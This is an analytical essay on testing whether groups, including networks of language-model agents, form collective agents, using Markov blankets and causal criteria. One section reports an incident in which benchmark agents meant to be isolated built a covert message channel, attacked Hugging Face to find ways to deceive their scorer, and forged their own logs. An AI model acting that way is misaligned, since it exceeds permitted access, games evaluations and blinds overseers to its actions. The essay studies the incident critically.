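The readings also don't depend on what is happening outside. Cars arrive in the morning and leave in the evening, unlike coin tosses. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow for this mismatch, because someone can reason correctly from false assumptions, so they don't need the steady state that the free energy principle requires. But it also means that a consistent reading is no evidence that a system's beliefs are about its actual surroundings.

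Every machine has a trivial reading, in which its beliefs never change. A light switch also has one in which they do. Let "on" mean that the switch is certain it is day, and "off" that it is certain it is night. In both positions it is also certain that nobody will ever touch it. The model therefore gives a touch zero probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't prescribe any belief after an event with zero probability. When someone flips the switch, it can go from certainty about day to certainty about night without breaking the rule. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could add conditions to exclude readings of this kind.

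Their definition does impose a constraint, however, and noise can make it very strict. Suppose any state of a machine can follow any other, whatever the input. The left side of the equation doesn't contain the new state y′, so the belief on the right must be the same for every y′, and only trivial readings remain. The transition probabilities don't matter, as long as none is zero. If a fault makes the car park counter jump to a random number even once in a million steps, the counter loses all its readings about coins.

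Virgo and colleagues prove this for machines with separate, countable states. The free energy principle is about continuous systems with constant random fluctuations, and they say its exact relation to their theory is still unclear. Exact readings seem likely to be too strict for such systems, as they are for a faulty counter. If we accept approximate readings instead, we have to decide how much error to tolerate, and a generous limit would again let us attribute beliefs to the counter.

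This account covers only perception so far. Virgo and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that we can also interpret as acting on goals, and they leave goals to future work. Adding goals would give the observer another choice to make. Closure depends less on the observer's choices, because how we interpret ants doesn't affect whether they raise their own replacements.

Virgo and colleagues mention that one way to choose between readings is to look beyond the system's own behaviour. A designer may have intended one of them, or natural selection may have favoured a system because one of them was roughly true. The car park counter was built to count cars, so the coins are irrelevant. If colonies survived because their foraging matched the supply of food, we have a reason to interpret the number of foragers as an estimate of that supply. A wheat market that grew up over centuries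 has no designer, and markets don't reproduce the way colonies do, so its history helps much less in deciding what it believes.

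## Applying the test to networks of AI systems

Researchers can rerun a group of language-model agents from an earlier point, or copy the group and cut the connections between the copied agents, which they can't do with a wheat market or an ant colony. Each agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The program gives the model a description of its situation, carries out the action the model outputs, adds the result to the description and repeats. Engineers can also record everything the agent reads and writes. A test based on Markov blankets should therefore have its best chance of working on these groups.

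### The four kinds of state in a language-model agent

*The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes a language-model agent formally. At each step t, the agent receives an input i_t and retrieves some items ω from its memory. It then computes an output

o_t = f(i_t, ω),

where f depends on the language model and on the external functions, or tools, that the agent can call. The input and the retrieved items make up the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes.

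These parts fit the four-way division of states quite naturally. In the table, the coach company has replaced Anna, Ben and Chloe with three language-model agents:

| State | In a language-model agent | In the agent that replaces Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | prompts, incoming messages, results of tools | a customer's question, a note about free seats |
| Active | outgoing messages, tool calls | the offer of a ticket, a charge to a bank card |
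| Internal | context, private reasoning, stored memory | what it has read and worked out about Friday's coach |
| External | users, files, websites, other agents | customers, the bank, the other two agents |

The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any text, are harder to classify. They are inside the agent, but they don't change while it works, and thousands of other agents may run on the same weights.

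An agent's output normally goes back into its own context, so its active states directly influence its internal states. That makes it an "ordinary" particle in Friston's classification, like the thermostat that can read its own switch.

The context is largely a copy of what has crossed the agent's boundary, so someone with the complete log could reconstruct most of it. The exception is private reasoning, the text that the model writes for its own use, which depends on both the log and the random numbers the program uses to pick each word. As long as those numbers are independent of the outside world, the agent's internal states can't contain information about the outside that the log lacks. Each agent therefore has a path blanket almost by definition, though, like the human ticket office, it usually has no state blanket.

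### Good records of too many boundaries

Logs can show exactly what each agent received. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records four agents solving a problem about painting rooms and a final agent collecting their answers. The "Math Solver" and the "Mathematical Analyst" received only the question. The "Programming Expert" also received the analyst's output, and the "Inspector" received the output of both the analyst and the programmer. All four returned 49. In another run with fewer connections, the programmer received only the question and still returned 49.

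A record like this shows which agents could have influenced which others, and the second run suggests that the analyst's message to the programmer made no difference to the answer. But the record doesn't show which agents belong together. Agents that interact only through logged inputs and outputs satisfy the main assumption behind the earlier result that every subset has a path blanket, so having a path blanket may not distinguish any of the roughly 10³⁶¹ subsets of 1,200 agents from the rest.

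Nobody seems to have published a Markov blanket analysis of a group of language-model agents, at least among the preprints that have appeared since June 2025. In the nearest work, *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), several language models cooperate to identify hidden variables in a causal graph, and each blanket surrounds a hidden variable rather than an agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of agents' behaviour to estimate their "empowerment", or their ability to influence the system they are in. This measure could also be useful for groups, but it doesn't locate a boundary.

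### Shared memory, short tasks and copies

De Vries's three conditions for a group agent might exclude some groups. One of them, E1, requires members to influence each other only through their boundaries. Whether a group meets E1 can depend on how we label shared memory. Suppose all three ticket agents read and edit one file containing the seating plan. If we count the file as part of their surroundings, like the trays for notes in the human office, E1 holds. If we count it as part of each agent's memory, one agent's edit changes another's internal state without any message, and E1 fails. De Vries allows influence through "shared environmental states", which favours the first reading, but on that reading almost any group of language-model agents will meet E1.

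E2 requires each member's own inference to run faster than the exchange between members. A language-model agent does nothing between inputs, so there are no rapid fluctuations to average out. If we instead count the hours an agent spends on a difficult problem as its inference, E2 fails in any busy group, because messages arrive long before the agent has finished.

E3, the collective steady state criterion, excludes groups of agents that exist for a single task, as it excluded juries. A permanent service that keeps replacing its agents may pass. But when the provider updates the model, every member's behaviour can change at once, and the old probabilities no longer apply.

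Copying creates a problem that human groups don't have. If an engineer makes the telephone agent by copying the website agent at noon, both have the name of a customer who wrote at eleven. If one agent is inside a proposed group and the other is outside, they share information that hasn't crossed the boundary since the group began. This violates the assumption, used to derive path blankets, that agents start without private information about one another. An investigator can restore that assumption by extending the log back to before the copy, if the earlier records were kept.

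### Agents with the same training

Agents that have never shared a context may still have the same weights. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a society of agents that interact through an economic mechanism with bids and wealth. All of them run on one frozen language model, and their different characters come entirely from their prompts. Any tendency the model acquired in training may therefore appear in every member, and in agents outside the society that use the same model.

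Suppose the model has a hidden tendency to favour one of two answers to a question, and the investigator considers each answer equally likely to be the favoured one. A team member and an outsider each give the favoured answer with probability 0.9. They never communicate, and the team's boundary contains nothing about the tendency. Their answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the information they share is

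I = 1 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits.

An exact blanket requires zero bits, so the team's boundary fails the test even though nothing has crossed it. The 0.32 bits disappear if the investigator knows which answer the model favours, because the outsider's answer then reveals nothing more about the member's.

The problem arises only if the tendency varies across the data. In a thousand runs with one model and one question, the favoured answer is always the same, and the member's occasional departures from it are unrelated to the outsider's. But a realistic log contains many questions and perhaps several models. The investigator could analyse each combination of model and question separately, though they might have only a few observations for each.

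Isolated copies offer a way round this. The investigator gives the same question to a fresh copy of the model that has no contact with the group, and adds its answer to what the test takes as known. If each copy also gives the favoured answer with probability 0.9, the leak shrinks quickly:

| Isolated copies consulted | Information still shared by member and outsider |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 bits |
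| 1 | 0.09 bits |
| 3 | 0.02 bits |

The copies need the same input text as the agents they represent, because a copy given only the question may favour a different answer from an agent that has just read forty pages of correspondence.

Shared training can also make separate agents look like a team. The two mathematicians in the painting problem agreed without communicating, presumably because 49 is the right answer. Agreement on a strange answer would look more like coordination, but it could also come from a habit both learned in training. If a hundred agents suddenly change course together, they may be following a common plan, or they may be copies of one model reacting separately to the same event.

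### A test that a group could fail

The methods in the earlier sections supply most of the parts for a better test. It would have four steps:

1. **Fix the variables beforehand.** The investigator names the group, its boundary, the period and the goal that the group supposedly has. This includes deciding how to turn text into data, for example by recording only whether a message offers a refund.
2. **Measure the leak.** The investigator calculates the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, given the boundary, the task, the model version and the answers of isolated copies.
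3. **Make two comparisons.** One is with random subsets that have as many members and boundary variables as the proposed group. The other is with non-communicating copies, which have the same models, prompts and outside inputs but receive no messages from each other.
4. **Predict new behaviour.** The investigator fits one model to the group as a single agent and another to its members as separate agents. The group passes only if the group model predicts better in circumstances that neither model has encountered.

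With a complete log as the boundary, the second step would find almost no leak for any subset. The step becomes informative when the investigator allows only a few boundary variables. Ten facts about dealings with customers might be enough to shield the three ticket agents as a group. A random trio of two ticket agents and a bakery's ordering agent would probably leak more, because the seating plan would be outside the group and the two ticket agents' notes about it would cross the boundary. A leak can also reveal a channel that nobody knew about.

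The comparison with non-communicating copies measures what interaction adds. Heins made a similar comparison when he switched off the social forces between fish. If the isolated ticket agents sell many seats twice and the connected ones hardly ever do, their messages reduce double sales. But a shared database that locks each seat after a sale would have the same effect, so this comparison alone can't identify a collective agent.

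The last step is fair only if the investigator limits the group model and the model of its members in the same way, for instance by giving them equal amounts of data and penalising each for its complexity. Otherwise, a complete model of every member, including how it responds to each message, would predict everything the group does, and no group model could do better. With these limits, a group might pass because its members are hard to model with the data available. This is a weakness of the test, although we describe people in terms of goals instead of neurons for the same reason.

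Suppose the proposed goal of the ticket agents is never to sell a seat twice. The investigator fits both models to ordinary weeks, then switches off the telephone agent and replaces Friday's coach with a smaller one. The group model predicts that the remaining agents will reorganise and keep double bookings rare, while the members' model predicts that each agent will carry on as usual. The group fails the test if double bookings become common.

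Even if the group passes, each agent may itself have the goal of preventing double bookings, as in the human office. With language-model agents, the investigator can check this by reading the prompts and putting a copy of each agent alone in situations where it could prevent a double booking or ignore one. If no agent pursues the goal alone but the group reliably does, that would be evidence that the goal belongs to the group. Being able to run this check is the best reason to try the test on AI systems first.

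### How much data the test needs

Twenty yes-or-no boundary variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. Testing whether inside and outside are independent given the boundary requires several observations of each state, or at least of the common ones.

Suppose all the states are equally likely and the investigator has 10,000 runs. About 99% of the runs will have a boundary state that occurs in no other run. A single observation can't show dependence, so these runs add nothing to a leak estimate based on simple counting. If an inside variable always matched an outside one, and each was equally likely to be yes or no, the true leak would be one bit, but the estimate would be only about 0.005 bits because there are too few runs.

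With more data, chance matches within each boundary state begin to look like dependence, which can make the estimate too high. Keeping this error below 0.01 bits would take about 76 million runs, even with only one yes-or-no variable on each side of the boundary.

The investigator can use less data by predicting instead of counting. One program predicts the outside from the boundary alone, a second predicts it from the boundary and the inside, and the investigator compares them on new runs. If the second is more accurate, there is a leak: the inside carries information about the outside that the boundary lacks. If it isn't, either there is no leak or the program was too weak to find it. The investigator should therefore first plant a known leak in the data and check that the program detects it.

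### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents formed without anyone having planned it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 of them set up a message board and used it to send over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the benchmark scored them.

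The case is useful for testing collective agency because it involved many agents and left records of their messages. The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and private reasoning. Nobody has a comparable record of what the members of a human crowd were thinking. But METR was investigating an incident, and did not calculate a Markov blanket or test whether the agents formed a single one.

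The case also shows why a diagram of a system is a poor guide to its boundaries. The agents had permission to install software packages from a shared store, and they left messages for each other by creating directories in the store's cache. The engineers' plan showed no connection between them. Measuring information leaks between the supposedly isolated agents could have given an early warning, provided the investigator first allowed for their shared training.

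Some of the behaviour can be interpreted as that of a group. Agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances to gain information for the others. METR thinks that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But many of them already had the same aim, because they had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the scorer. Recruiters also approached agents that had little of their budget left, and told one that its run no longer had any scoring value to lose, which would make the sacrifice small.

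The speed at which agents joined the attack is equally ambiguous. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% soon took part. The board may have made something like a collective decision, or hundreds of agents with similar training may have reacted to the same messages in the same way. METR mentions a general inclination to help "peers". Testing isolated copies that could read the same messages but not reply could help distinguish these explanations. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

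Several other things that the test needs are missing:

- **A comparison group.** The data cover only agents that used the board at some point. They leave out the tens of thousands that OpenAI also started.
- **Complete traffic.** Agents also communicated in other ways, including on smaller boards, and the datasets lack a small fraction of the relevant activity.
- **Exact times.** METR had to reconstruct the timestamps. A path blanket depends on what happened before what, so even small errors could matter when agents reply quickly.
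- **Trustworthy logs.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show one command while the computer ran another. The cases that METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out others.

The forged commands are a problem for the whole approach because a blanket test treats the log as the boundary, which is reasonable only if the members can't change the log.

Something close to an experiment occurred early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the central coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. If the remaining agents had reorganised and continued, that would have been evidence of a robust group goal, so their failure to do so counts slightly against one. But the attack had produced little that was useful for deceiving the scorer, so a group with that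 goal would also have had a good reason to give up.

### A formula for five agents

In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) combine the free energy principle with game theory and assign an energy to every possible coalition of agents. From this they predict that an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise, because an agent with very precise senses reacts too strongly to its own private noise. They claim to have confirmed this prediction for groups in artificial systems.

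The artificial system is a team of five agents that supposedly learn to navigate to a target. Bouchaffra and colleagues did not train any agents. They calculated the value of a coalition of k agents from a formula,

v(k) = −½k log 2π + ½ log(1 + kβ) − ½ − αβ²k/5,

where β is the precision of the senses and the last term is a penalty for too much of it. An agent's influence is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds as the agents join one at a time. For five identical agents, this is one fifth of v(5) − v(0), or

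influence = constant + (1/10) log(1 + 5β) − αβ²/5.

Influence would only rise without the penalty, which creates a peak where β(1 + 5β) = 1.25/α. Bouchaffra and colleagues state that they chose α = 0.0345 to put the peak at 2.59, which is the result they report. With α = 0.1, the peak would have been at about 1.48. The 100 "independent runs" at each level of precision differ only in the random noise they added to the answer. Their results for neurons and fish come from the same formula with other group sizes and penalties, so the agreement between the three is no evidence of a universal law.

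The formula also doesn't follow from the paper's model, in which each agent has its own independent hidden state and observes only that state. The free energy of a coalition is then the sum of its members' free energies, but the term log(1 + kβ) is not a sum of that kind.

The paper also doesn't calculate a Markov blanket. Its collective free energy concerns a probability distribution over coalitions, so minimising it doesn't give the group beliefs about its surroundings. Bouchaffra and colleagues acknowledge that the exact method has to evaluate every subset of agents, which is about a trillion subsets for 40 different agents. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether real artificial agents form a larger agent.

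### A criterion without blankets

The last step of the proposed test closely resembles a causal criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). Under that criterion, a group is a collective agent to the extent that treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour, including under interventions. If the group model is valid, an intervention gives the same probabilities whether one works out its consequences in the detailed model of the members and then summarises them for the group, or first translates the intervention into the group model and works out the consequences there.

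Jørgensen and colleagues take their main example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an actor-critic system, the critic tries to predict the reward accurately, and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims to maximise the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, a single agent that does maximise it is a valid model of the two together. Maximising the reward is thus a goal of the whole that its members don't share, the sort of goal that was missing from the ticket office.

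A common goal is not enough to make two agents act as one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if each agent only makes the best response to the other's current choice, the pair can get stuck with both choosing 0, since neither gains by changing alone. Identical copies of a language model with identical instructions could be in the same position.

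To see how well the criterion works in practice, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, trained a neural network to translate these changes into the preferences of whole countries, and tested the predictions on 500 new changes. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the original outcome:

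| How a country decides | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The top result was predictable, because that rule adds up the citizens' preferences, which gives the country preferences of exactly the form the group model assumes. The model also did well with the median vote, which is a better test. It did worse than the baseline with a random dictator, so the criterion can give a negative answer, although part of the error may come from the unpredictable choice of dictator. The baseline is weak, and the study doesn't compare the group model with a stronger alternative that models the citizens as separate voters.

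The criterion also lets everything qualify as an agent, because a system with constant preferences is indifferent to all outcomes and so behaves optimally whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if the way it chooses changes in response to how the rest of the system works. This excludes the two wheels on an axle, which would turn the same way even if grass led somewhere else. The researchers also prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if its members' ways of choosing never change in this sense, provided the group model keeps all the information on which the group's choice depends.

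Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results on language-model agents, for example to rule out collusion between two models that are supposed to criticise each other in a debate, but they report no such experiment. To apply their proof, an investigator would have to decide what counts as an agent's way of choosing. The ticket agents' weights are frozen, so they stay the same when customers begin to prefer Saturdays, which suggests that the group is not a non-trivial agent. But the agents read about the new preference and start to sell differently, so an investigator who describes their behaviour week by week would see their way of choosing change.
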